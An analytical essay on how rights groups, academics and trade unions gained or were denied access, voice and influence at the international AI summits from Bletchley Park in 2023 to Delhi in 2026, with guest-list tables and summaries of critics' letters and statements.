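# Civil society, academics and trade unions at the international AI summits

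## The four summits and the groups outside government and industry

At the international AI summits, heads of government, ministers and technology companies discuss how to develop and govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Governments endorse a joint text at each summit, and companies often announce their own promises. Rights groups, university researchers and trade unions have sought to take part from the start, with uneven success.

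### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government devoted the first summit, on 1–2 November 2023, to the safety of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), focused on misuse of the models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of human control over advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international and domestic processes. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

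South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21–22 May 2024 and widened the theme to safety, innovation and inclusivity, as listed in the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the summit's texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration, which has an annex on cooperation in safety science. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer Ministerial Statement, but neither text lists China among its endorsers.

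France held the AI Action Summit on 10–11 February 2025. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, and the programme ranged from investment and culture to the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. An early list of signatories to the Paris statement, from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed the statement, but the United States and the UK did not. The British government complained that it was not clear enough on global governance and national security, while the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment.

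India's AI Impact Summit, held on 16–20 February 2026, was the first in a Global Majority country. The term, like the older "Global South", refers to Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live. The Indian government organised the summit around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, the use of AI in science, and wider access to computing and data. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune (2026) reported 88 when the text came out, a day later than most people had expected. This time the United States, the UK and China all endorsed it. Most of the initiatives in the declaration are labelled "voluntary".

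The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced in July 2026 that the Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

### A series without standing rules

No treaty established these summits, and no permanent staff carries the work from one host to the next. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) describe the model as ad hoc, with no governing framework, secretariat or coordinating body. They have a stake in the subject, since they want more room for groups like theirs. They work for the Global Network Initiative, a coalition on free expression and privacy, and for a research centre at National Law University Delhi, and they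 ran a large event at the Delhi summit. But the institutional gap they describe is easy to see in how the summits get their hosts.

The choice of Switzerland as the next host is the clearest case of organisations outside government having no opportunity to comment on where a summit is held. Governments had published no call for candidates and no criteria. In January 2026 the Swiss Federal Council (2026) confirmed that it intended to hold a summit in Geneva in 2027. It had prepared the plan in close contact with India, and said the final decision would be made at the Delhi summit. Swissinfo (2026) reported that on 19 February the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told a working session of leaders and ministers in Delhi that his country was "ready to host" and named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028. A month later, Hickok and colleagues still treated the Emirates' role as unconfirmed.

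Each host of an AI summit decides how many people may come, which organisations qualify, which rooms they may enter and when invitations go out. The summits have no equivalent of the standing rules that many UN bodies have for outsiders. A non-governmental organisation with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council, for example, keeps that status from one session to the next and can plan its staff and budget around it. The British government limited its summit to around 100 participants because it wanted "a small and focused discussion". The Seoul hosts invited "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme*. India admitted the general public and accredited sessions organised by civil society groups.

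That range is the main argument for the loose arrangement, since India could open its summit far more widely than Britain had without asking any other government to agree. But a host can also withdraw access. According to Hickok and colleagues, civil society could not attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke at Delhi, when heads of state and company executives were in the hall. They write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". An excluded group has nobody to appeal to and no rule to cite, and attending one summit gives a group no claim to a place at the next.

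Groups also face practical difficulties. A charity that wants to attend the Geneva summit learned the host sixteen months ahead and the dates less than a year ahead, and must still find out whom to ask for a pass. Hickok and colleagues argue that this keeps civil society in a cycle of reacting, and they worry that groups from the Global Majority in particular will stop taking part when the summit returns to Europe. That seems right, at least for small organisations. A large foundation or a university with a government relations office can manage a late invitation, but a group of four people in Dhaka or Lagos that needs a visa and a grant for the air fare often cannot.

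### Civil society, academics and trade unions

Civil society means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, charities and campaign groups. Many governments stretch the term to cover trade unions and sometimes universities. The Bletchley Declaration listed "companies, civil society and academia" as those who would need to work with states, and the Seoul leaders used nearly the same list. None of the main texts from the four summits mentions trade unions by name, though the Paris statement refers to "social dialogue", the usual term for talks between unions, employers and governments. The groups are worth distinguishing because they differ in whom they speak for and in what they can offer or withhold.

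Trade union members pay dues, elect their leaders and can vote them out, so when a union official tells a minister what workers want from AI, a sceptic can check the basis for the claim. Unions also negotiate agreements with employers, which are legally enforceable in many countries, and their bargaining is backed by the possibility of a strike. They have little to bargain over at an AI summit. The technology companies there are employers, but they have not come to negotiate with anyone's workforce, so unions have to lobby like everyone else.

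Rights groups and campaign groups represent causes. Some have large memberships, but many have only a small professional staff and a few funders, and their standing depends on their record and the evidence they bring. They can embarrass a government, or lend it legitimacy by attending. They also disagree about what matters. One group may work on facial recognition and discrimination in welfare systems, and another on catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale through misuse or loss of human control. A host who invites "civil society" may invite only one side of that disagreement. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it found the text vague and unambitious.

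Academics offer expertise and usually attend as individuals, with no constituency to report back to and no obligation to hold a common position. Ministers listen to them largely because they seem disinterested, so a scientist who campaigns hard for a particular policy may lose some credibility. Academics are split in much the same way as campaigners. AI-ethics researchers study present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power, while other scientists study what frontier models might do if they escaped control. The second group had an early advantage in the official meetings. At Seoul, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers' session drew on the interim International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large panel of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

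These categories overlap. The Global Network Initiative's members include technology companies as well as rights groups and academics, and many professors sit on the boards of charities. The distinction still matters when reading a guest list, because a government can fill its non-industry seats with distinguished computer scientists and announce that it has consulted widely, without inviting anyone who is accountable to workers or to people refused a loan by an algorithm.

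### Declarations, voluntary commitments and side events

Summits produce declarations, which governments endorse, and voluntary commitments, which are usually made by companies. Neither is legally enforceable, and a government that ignores a declaration faces at most some embarrassment. The best-known voluntary commitments are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024 (2024), in which sixteen firms promised, among other things, to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. Other firms joined later. At Delhi, companies made another set, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, separate from the declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

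Company promises tend to be more specific than declarations, so breaches are easier to spot. At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Outsiders could name the promise and the firms, but could do no more. The summits have no body that monitors what governments or companies do afterwards. Hickok and colleagues call this gap an accountability deficit.

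An organisation that wants to change a summit declaration has to reach governments early. EU member states completed a written vote on endorsing the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). Drafts also travel through closed channels. A revised version of the Delhi text, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), went to a working party of national officials marked "LIMITE", which restricts distribution. The number of endorsing countries was still blank, but the first lines were almost word for word those of the final declaration. Governments may well keep negotiating a sentence or two until the last night. However, a speaker who proposes a new paragraph from a conference stage is probably doing so after most delegations have their instructions.

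It therefore matters whether a group takes part in the official track or in a side event. The official track consists of the meetings run by the host government, where ministers, leaders and invited companies talk and governments agree texts. At Seoul, these were an online session for leaders on the first day and a session for ministers on the second, which included some figures from industry, academia and civil society. A side event is timed to coincide with a summit but held outside the official track. The host may accredit it, list it in the programme and even lend it a room, but it is still a side event because nobody there is negotiating. Paris had around 100 side events over some ten days, some of them run by the French government. CSIS observed that participants other than industry and investors seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

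### Access, voice and influence

"Participation" can therefore mean very different things, and hosts have an interest in leaving it vague. It helps to separate three degrees of it. Access means being in the room. Voice means being heard, through a speaking slot, a seat at a round table or a written submission that an official reads. Influence means changing the agenda of the meeting or the wording of what governments and companies sign.

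A group can have access and voice without influence, as an invented case shows. A charity in Nairobi helps people to challenge automated refusals of credit. The host of the next summit accredits it and gives its director a pass for every day (access). She speaks for eight minutes on a panel about trustworthy AI and asks that the declaration include a right to human review of such decisions. A minister in the audience praises the idea in his own remarks (voice). But the delegations settled their text the week before, and the official who runs the panels has not been told to pass anything on to the drafters. The declaration does not include the right, and the subject is not on the following year's agenda either. The host counts the charity in its figures for civil society participation, although the charity has had no influence.

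Hickok and colleagues believe that this is roughly what has happened across the series. They describe a "participation paradox" in which outside groups receive more and more invitations to speak on panels but are still excluded from setting agendas and making decisions. Whether they are right is hard to establish. Access can be checked against a guest list and voice against a programme, but a claim about influence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If a union asks for a sentence on working conditions and the sentence appears, the host may have planned to include it all along. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after the union's submission, or an official's explanation of why it changed, but such evidence is scarce because distribution of the drafts is restricted.

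People and groups can influence a summit without attending it. A campaign group may change a summit text by persuading its own government's negotiators a month ahead, and a scientific report can shape the agenda even if most of its contributors are not there.

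## Who was on the guest lists, from Bletchley to Delhi

Access is the easiest of the three degrees of participation to check, at least for the first two summits. Organisers published lists of the organisations that attended Bletchley and Seoul, and neither list includes a trade union. There seem to be no comparable lists for Paris and Delhi, so the evidence comes from entry rules, rounded attendance figures and attendees' accounts.

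### The Bletchley and Seoul lists

The UK government listed the confirmed attendees at Bletchley Park under four headings and later used the same headings for Seoul. The table leaves out the host governments because only the Seoul list includes them.

| Heading | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Governments other than the hosts | 27 | 18 |
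| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | **120** | **48** |
| Trade unions under any heading | 0 | 0 |

Seoul was a smaller meeting, with its leaders' session online, so fewer bodies of every kind were listed. Academia and civil society fell the most, from nearly two in five of the listed bodies at Bletchley to fewer than one in five. Companies had been the smaller group at Bletchley but outnumbered them two to one at Seoul.

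Six of the nine organisations at Seoul had also been at Bletchley: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute. The newcomers were two Korean universities and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises public testing of AI systems. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, two prominent American critics of AI's present harms, had been at Bletchley but were not on the Seoul list. None of the nine at Seoul came from Africa or Latin America.

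The guest lists applied their headings loosely. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, was listed under academia at Bletchley and under industry at Seoul. At Bletchley the Canadian company Cohere was listed under industry, while its research arm, Cohere for AI, was under academia and civil society. The Omidyar Group, best known for philanthropy, was listed among the companies. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries, half of which had their headquarters in the United States. The other six included trade bodies such as techUK. Moving a few names between headings would not change the overall balance between the groups much.

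### What "academia and civil society" meant at Bletchley

The 46 bodies under this heading have little in common. The table below groups them roughly by their main line of work, though some could go in more than one row.

| Type of body | Number | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their institutes | 17 | Including Oxford, Stanford, Columbia, Birmingham, Cork, Córdoba and Singapore |
| Academies and research institutes | 6 | Royal Society, British Academy, Alan Turing Institute, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Mila, Institute for Advanced Study |
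| Groups working mainly on AI safety or catastrophic risk | 6 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute |
| AI-ethics and digital rights groups | 5 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation |
| General policy think tanks | 3 | Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, RAND Corporation |
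| Public bodies | 3 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, African Commission on Human and People's Rights, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Private funders | 1 | Open Philanthropy |
| Mixed or hard to place | 5 | Cohere for AI, Collective Intelligence Project, Partnership on AI, Real ML, Responsible AI UK |

Half of the 46 bodies are universities, academies or research institutes. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British state research funder, and the African Commission is an organ of the African Union, so neither is civil society in the usual sense. The heading includes no consumer association and no large human rights organisation such as Amnesty International. Only six bodies are clearly based in the Global Majority, and none of those is a rights group independent of governments.

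The guest list had nearly equal numbers of safety groups and ethics groups. A week after the summit, MPs questioned two of the organisers in a hearing published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The MP Dawn Butler said that some organisations had felt left out. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technologies, answered that press reports had "massively oversold" the division between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential risk. He said the published list favoured neither.

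He was right about the numbers, at least for the eleven groups whose position is clear from their work. The 17 universities are harder to judge, since a university can employ people on both sides and the list does not name the people each one sent. His answer also did not address part of the complaint, because a balance between two kinds of specialist organisation does not give workers or affected communities a seat. Both were among the concerns of the more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners who had signed an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, which NEN reported under the charge that Big Tech dominated the summit.

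### Why about 100 people

The organisers' reasons for keeping Bletchley small came mostly from Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. In posts on X reported in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, he said that the venue was small and that the government wanted a tightly focused meeting, far smaller than the UN climate conferences. This meant "very tough decisions about invitations". In posts quoted by Tech Monitor, he said he expected the places to be "roughly split" between ministers, chief executives, academics and international civil society. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but he said that companies would have to be "building the most powerful models". He denied that this would protect the big firms from competition, saying the point was to scrutinise companies whose systems might be dangerous.

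The first reason is weak because the government chose the venue. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, conceded to UKTN (2023) that the size limit was a "downside of Bletchley Park", but added that it had brought discipline to the attendance and the agenda.

The argument for keeping the summit focused is better, because a hundred people can hold a discussion that a thousand cannot. Clifford, who had joined the department only ten weeks before the hearing, also told the MPs that the summit had to happen quickly because more powerful models were due in 2024. But the organisers did not apply his test for companies very strictly. The final list included the cybersecurity companies Darktrace and Trail of Bits, the defence company Helsing, the chip designer ARM, and Sony. Since there was room for these companies, a lack of space cannot fully explain the absence of a union.

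Nobody on the list represented a workers' organisation. Clifford's evidence makes it harder to defend that absence by arguing that jobs were outside the summit's scope because the government had left mass automation to other processes. He told the MPs that the agenda had included risks from integrating AI into society, and that he regarded bias as a safety issue. At one round table, the new AI Safety Institute demonstrated that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class.

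The UK government held events before the summit for groups that would not be attending. In its summary of this engagement, it acknowledged that summit attendance was limited and described 24 events, held with partners including the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. Ministers attended most of the events. Participants raised issues including job losses, discrimination and disinformation. The government published a digest of their views without attributing any to a named organisation, so groups absent from the summit could contribute but could not easily trace what happened to the points they raised.

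### A list published on the eve

The British government did not publish the guest list for the Bletchley summit until 31 October 2023, the day before the meeting opened, according to its log of updates to the summit page. The Citizens, a British non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, had repeatedly asked the responsible department for the list that month. About two weeks before the summit, officials replied that "we do not confirm attendees this far in advance" and called this normal for such summits, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*.

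The department's reason is fair for heads of government, because their plans change late and a premature list would have invited stories about who had snubbed Sunak. It is less persuasive for universities and charities. If the government had published even the non-government half of the list in mid-October, unions and human rights organisations could have pointed out the gap while there was still time to fill it.

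### What a list of organisations leaves out

The 120 bodies listed for Bletchley outnumber the 100 or so people Clifford had announced. Perhaps more people came than he planned, or one person accounted for two entries. Yoshua Bengio, for example, belongs to both Mila and the Université de Montréal, and both are on the list. The list does not name individuals or show how many people each organisation sent. LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* noted that it did not specify who would represent each country either.

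The list's academia and civil society section includes ARIA, which Clifford chaired, and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, where the prime minister's other representative, Jonathan Black, was a fellow. Other people may have represented these institutions at Bletchley, but the list doesn't show whether the two entries refer to independent guests or to the organisers.

The invitations to Bletchley were also unequal, which a list of guests doesn't show. Clifford told the MPs that day two "had a separate invite list". On the first day, which he described as broad and inclusive, guests discussed risks at round tables. On the second, the technology secretary chaired a session for ministers from all 28 countries, which Clifford called "country-only". Sunak chaired another for a smaller set of like-minded governments and nine AI developers, where they agreed that governments would test new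 models before release. Seven of the nine developers had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, and the organisers added the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company.

Clifford mentioned no civil society organisation in either session. Byline Times quoted the government's advance description of the second day as "a small group of governments, companies and experts", so some academics may have been in the room. Either way, the 46 bodies that outnumbered the companies on the guest list had no comparable presence where the companies made their main promise. Clifford would not discuss individual contributions to the closed sessions, so outsiders cannot tell how long any rights group spoke, or whether one spoke at all.

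### Paris: a thousand guests and two different days

The Paris summit was roughly ten times the size of Bletchley, but guests still needed an invitation. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised delegations from almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from companies and civil society, "invited on an inclusive basis" and chosen for their "commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". Taken literally, the second condition required guests to agree with the host, but the French do not seem to have applied it so strictly, since some of the summit's critics got in.

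Access varied by day. On 10 February the Grand Palais hosted a forum of talks and round tables for governments, businesses, civil society, researchers, artists and journalists. That evening Macron gave a dinner at the Élysée Palace for other leaders and "a few leading figures" in AI. On 11 February the Grand Palais hosted the leaders' plenary, with "high-level guests" from companies, civil society and international organisations. Businesses had their own event across the city at Station F, a start-up campus. The public could attend cultural events on the weekend of 8 and 9 February, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), but could not enter the Grand Palais.

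Even the first day was hard to get into. *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), an analysis from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported that it was extremely difficult for any civil society organisation to get a ticket. It added that governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. That seems to conflict with the press kit, which put civil society guests in the plenary. Both accounts can be true if the hosts admitted only a few chosen guests to the plenary, or if governments also met separately.

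No guest list for the Paris summit seems to be public, although the French government did publish the membership of the working groups that prepared it. The total attendance is also uncertain. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, put attendance on the first day at almost 1,000, while The News International's *World and tech leaders grapple with AI challenges at Paris summit* reported around 1,500 guests. CSIS gave more than 1,000 participants for the summit as a whole. Some of these figures may include official delegations or journalists. None is broken down by type of organisation, so the calculation that is possible for Bletchley and Seoul can't be done for Paris.

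The best evidence on the mix of guests comes from attendees. Maricarmen Sequera, who runs the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, attended at the Grand Palais. TEDIC's *AI Action Summit* described a noticeable lack of civil society organisations, especially from Latin America. It quoted another Latin American group, Derechos Digitales, as finding that most representatives came from Europe and North America. These are impressions from organisations that want more seats for their region, but they are consistent with the lists from the first two summits, which can be checked. Those lists include one Latin American body out of 46 at Bletchley and none out of nine at Seoul.

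### Delhi: open doors, except on the fourth day

India did not require an invitation, and the public came in very large numbers. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives a recorded figure of 600,000 participants, compared with 100 at Bletchley and just over 1,000 in Paris. Other sources give much lower figures. Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026) reported an estimated 50,000 people at the main venue. *THE TALK* (2026), a daily bulletin from the Indian consumer policy group CUTS, reported nearly 200,000 participants on the second day alone.

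These figures probably count different things. The summit lasted five days and had an exhibition attached, so a total of daily entries would count someone who came every day five times. Counted that way, 600,000 would mean an average of 120,000 entries a day, which is compatible with a peak near 200,000. The estimate of 50,000 covers one venue, and may refer to a single day or to the people inside at one time. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the CUTS figure, which comes from a bulletin written at the same venue. None of the three sources explains how attendance was counted, so the safest conclusion is that attendance was in the many tens of thousands and that 600,000 should not be read as the number of different people.

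Attendance at Delhi also doesn't measure participation in the sense that matters for the declaration. Many visitors came hoping to find a job or funding for a non-profit project, and Devex reported criticism that the event felt at times more like a jobs fair than a diplomatic meeting. At Bletchley, nearly all of the 100 people sat at round tables with ministers or company heads. A fair comparison would need the number of outsiders who did the same at Delhi.

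Openness still had value. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, told Devex she had enjoyed talking in the corridors with young Indians who were using AI in businesses and social projects. Hardly any of them would have been invited to Bletchley. But the crowds also drove senior people elsewhere. Several delegates told Devex that some of the best conversations happened at private dinners in nearby hotels, which left fewer chances for people from technology, development and civil society to meet. An open conference can therefore shift conversations to invitation-only gatherings that don't publish their guest lists.

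The exception was 19 February, the day of Modi's speech, when the organisers kept civil society out. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objected to this on a panel in the last session of the last day, held in what Alanoca and Okolo call "a far-off room". By their account, she welcomed the first summit that was not invitation-only, but noted the paradox that civil society was shut out of the main discussions while the heads of the big technology companies were there.

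Whoever drew up the rules for that day chose to give places to company executives and none to people from rights groups. Security must have played a part with so many heads of state in one building, and it would justify a smaller audience and thorough checks. But it does not explain why only executives were admitted, since the organisers could have screened people from rights groups in the same way.

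### Dates, money and visas

The Delhi summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and Nelson argued that this kept important participants away. The timing was odd for a summit that presented itself as the Global Majority's own, because the Lunar New Year is the main family holiday in China, Vietnam and Singapore, and Ramadan matters to most people in Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and much of the Middle East and West Africa. Governments could send another official, but a small organisation with only one person working on AI could not. Nobody seems to have counted how many people declined because of the dates.

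Some speakers who did reach Delhi missed their own panels because of long security queues and standstill traffic, according to Devex. CUTS also complained of poor connectivity and limited amenities. Such problems affect everyone, but they do the most harm to visitors whose only chance to be heard is a single panel and who, unlike chief executives, can't meet ministers elsewhere.

Open registration does not help small organisations with air fares and visas, which they struggle to arrange at short notice, or with hotel bills, which tend to rise when a city hosts a large summit. A summit in India spares Indian organisations the journey and the visa application, while one in Europe does the same for Europeans, who already have more money and easier travel.

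Broad participation will therefore be harder to achieve in Geneva than in Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo point to the visa and budget barriers of a summit in one of the world's most expensive cities, and ask the organisers for dates that suit people from different regions and "meaningful support" for the participants who need it most. Hickok and colleagues share this concern about Geneva and argue that paying for travel will not be enough by itself. The fourth day at Delhi supports their argument, since the people who could not enter the hall had already paid for the journey.

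## What rights groups and AI-ethics researchers objected to

Critics of the summits have made four complaints that are often treated as one: hosts left out the people AI affects most, the companies that build AI had too much say, the meetings dealt with the wrong risks, and governments settled for voluntary promises when they should have passed laws. A host can fix one of these problems without fixing the others. The British government could have invited ten trade unions to Bletchley and still spent both days on bioweapons, and India admitted almost anyone who registered but still asked companies for voluntary commitments.

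### The letter to Rishi Sunak

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister. Three British bodies coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; Open Rights Group, which works on privacy and free expression online; and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions. Amnesty International, Liberty, Consumers International, Mozilla and several of the world's largest union confederations signed. Some people who had advised the government also signed, including Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the official AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had been interim chair of another advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

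The letter's signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". They also objected that the event was closed and preoccupied with remote existential risks, and listed harms that people already suffer, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for a loan, biometric surveillance and "discredited predictive policing". They linked the two objections by pointing out that the corporations building frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules.

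The signatories asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for a wide range of experts and for the communities most exposed to harm, both at the summit and in the work after it. They did not ask for a law, a specific number of seats or a change to the declaration. Such a broad demand probably made it easier for teachers' unions, privacy campaigners and a software foundation to sign together. It was also easy for the government to deflect, since ministers could say they were already listening.

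Connected by Data's log of coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), lists 49 entries for a single week, including an exclusive in the Financial Times and the BBC's main evening news. Several entries are the same agency story on different websites, and some of the coverage was imprecise. Verdict, for example, described the signatories as union groups and officials. Still, groups that mostly had no place at Bletchley got their objection into a good deal of the reporting on the summit.

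### The government's answer

The UK government does not seem to have replied to the letter directly. Its closest response was its summary of pre-summit engagement, which officials updated the next day. In it, the government described a "truly inclusive public dialogue" with hundreds of people and organisations at its events and more online, and said their views had helped to shape the discussions at Bletchley. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had also hosted a round table with civil society groups, according to the government's introduction to the summit.

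According to an opinion piece in City AM, *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*, the only official events before the AI Safety Summit that were open to everyone were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn. The technology researcher Stephanie Hare argued in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection from the London defence think tank RUSI, that official events beforehand were no substitute for including civil society in the summit itself.

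The order of events supports Hare. By the government's own account, ministers published the summit's five objectives before inviting views. Participants had no part in setting the agenda and could make only minor additions. Officials reported that people at the events "broadly agreed" with the frontier risks on the agenda and also raised other harms, then confirmed that the summit would mainly address frontier risks. They also said that the new AI Safety Institute would study social harms such as bias. The consultation may have contributed to this, but the summary doesn't show whether it did.

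### Dissent from inside Bletchley

Some of the summit's guests also objected, in a statement issued on 1 November, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* counted 11 organisations behind it, but the published text has 12 signatories, of whom seven are organisations and five are individuals listed with their institutions. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and Alondra Nelson, who criticised the Delhi summit from its stage two years later. Despite the statement's "post-summit" title, the summit had another day to run, though it was probably over for most of the signatories because the second day had a separate, smaller invitation list.

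These attendees asked for measures the letter had left out. They wanted governments to enforce the laws that already applied to AI and then pass new ones, with independent testing at every stage of development and use, legal liability, redress for people harmed and sanctions that regulators could impose. They also wanted safety research to be free of industry influence, and wrote that companies should not "assign and mark their own homework".

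The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the statement, which complicates the usual picture of ethics researchers against safety researchers. It could sign because the text does not dismiss future risks. The signatories called action on present harms "critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones. Scientific American reported that they thought the summit was doing the world a disservice by focusing on future risks, which is harsher than what they wrote. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the magazine more cautiously that the signatories worried the narrow focus "might distract" from harms already under way.

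The signatories who went to Bletchley kept speaking out, and the summit gave at least one of them a platform. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, another signatory, reported back from a round table on the risks of integrating frontier models into society. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, she called for tests that include "societal metrics" and account for where people use a system. The statement makes much the same point, that researchers cannot establish safety in a laboratory alone.

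Attending also had drawbacks. The government could point to well-known critics on its guest list, and the signatories admitted that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for the communities concerned. AI Now reduced these drawbacks by signing both texts, which let it protest with the groups outside before dissenting as an attendee. Its absence from the Seoul list does not appear to have been a punishment, since the Ada Lovelace Institute signed the same statement and was on the list.

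### Exclusion in Seoul and Delhi

Korean groups complained more pointedly about exclusion. On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit, six of them published a joint statement. The six included the digital rights network Jinbonet, the campaign group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the digital committee of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers. In Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the groups welcomed the summit's aim but wrote that its official website did not properly disclose how it would run or who would take part, and that organisations critical of the Korean government's AI policies "were not even invited".

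The UK government's participants list is consistent with this. It has two Korean universities under academia and civil society, and none of the six groups. The list doesn't show whether the groups were excluded deliberately or left out because it was short and drawn up in a hurry. But the hosts had made "inclusivity" one of the summit's three themes, and to the groups this meant that poorer countries and marginalised people should help govern AI as well as receive its benefits. They also wanted the discussion to move from "an elite club of a few developed countries" to a forum where all countries could take part.

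India's summit partly met that wish. Carnegie Endowment, in a report on a 2025 technology conference, called the preparations "deeply consultative" and said they included engaging more than 500 organisations and holding dialogue sessions in cities from Cape Town to Tokyo. That figure doesn't show how many were rights groups, or what officials did with their advice.

Apar Gupta, the founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, looked instead at who ran the sessions. In *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, Gupta (2026) found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of the programme's 793 public events, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. That leaves roughly 200 events for everyone else, far more than any earlier summit had offered. Gupta's better argument is that chief executives had their own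 round table and leaders had a plenary, but labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no equivalent. He also did a rough keyword search and found words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" mostly absent from the titles of high-level sessions, though this is weaker evidence because speakers often stray from their titles.

When the summit closed, Erika Guevara Rosas of Amnesty International said in the statement *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights had been "woefully absent from the start". Her criticism is fair if she meant that nobody had to respond to the people in the civil society sessions, but the number of those sessions makes it hard to defend as a claim about attendance.

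### From writing the rules to attracting investment

At Bletchley, critics feared that companies would write their own rules. Scientific American noted that even the summit's main term, "frontier AI", echoed the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers had set up to police themselves. Schaake told the magazine that the process should be independent and "not an opportunity for capture by companies". The organisers answered that they had invited the big developers in order to scrutinise them, which is reasonable at a meeting about the dangers of their products.

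That defence works less well for the two later summits. Amber Sinha, who directs the network European Digital Rights, argued in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026) that France and India had both run theirs as trade events, mainly to attract private investment in domestic AI. Sinha wrote that India expected more than $200 billion over two years. A government seeking that much investment has little reason to question the investors in public.

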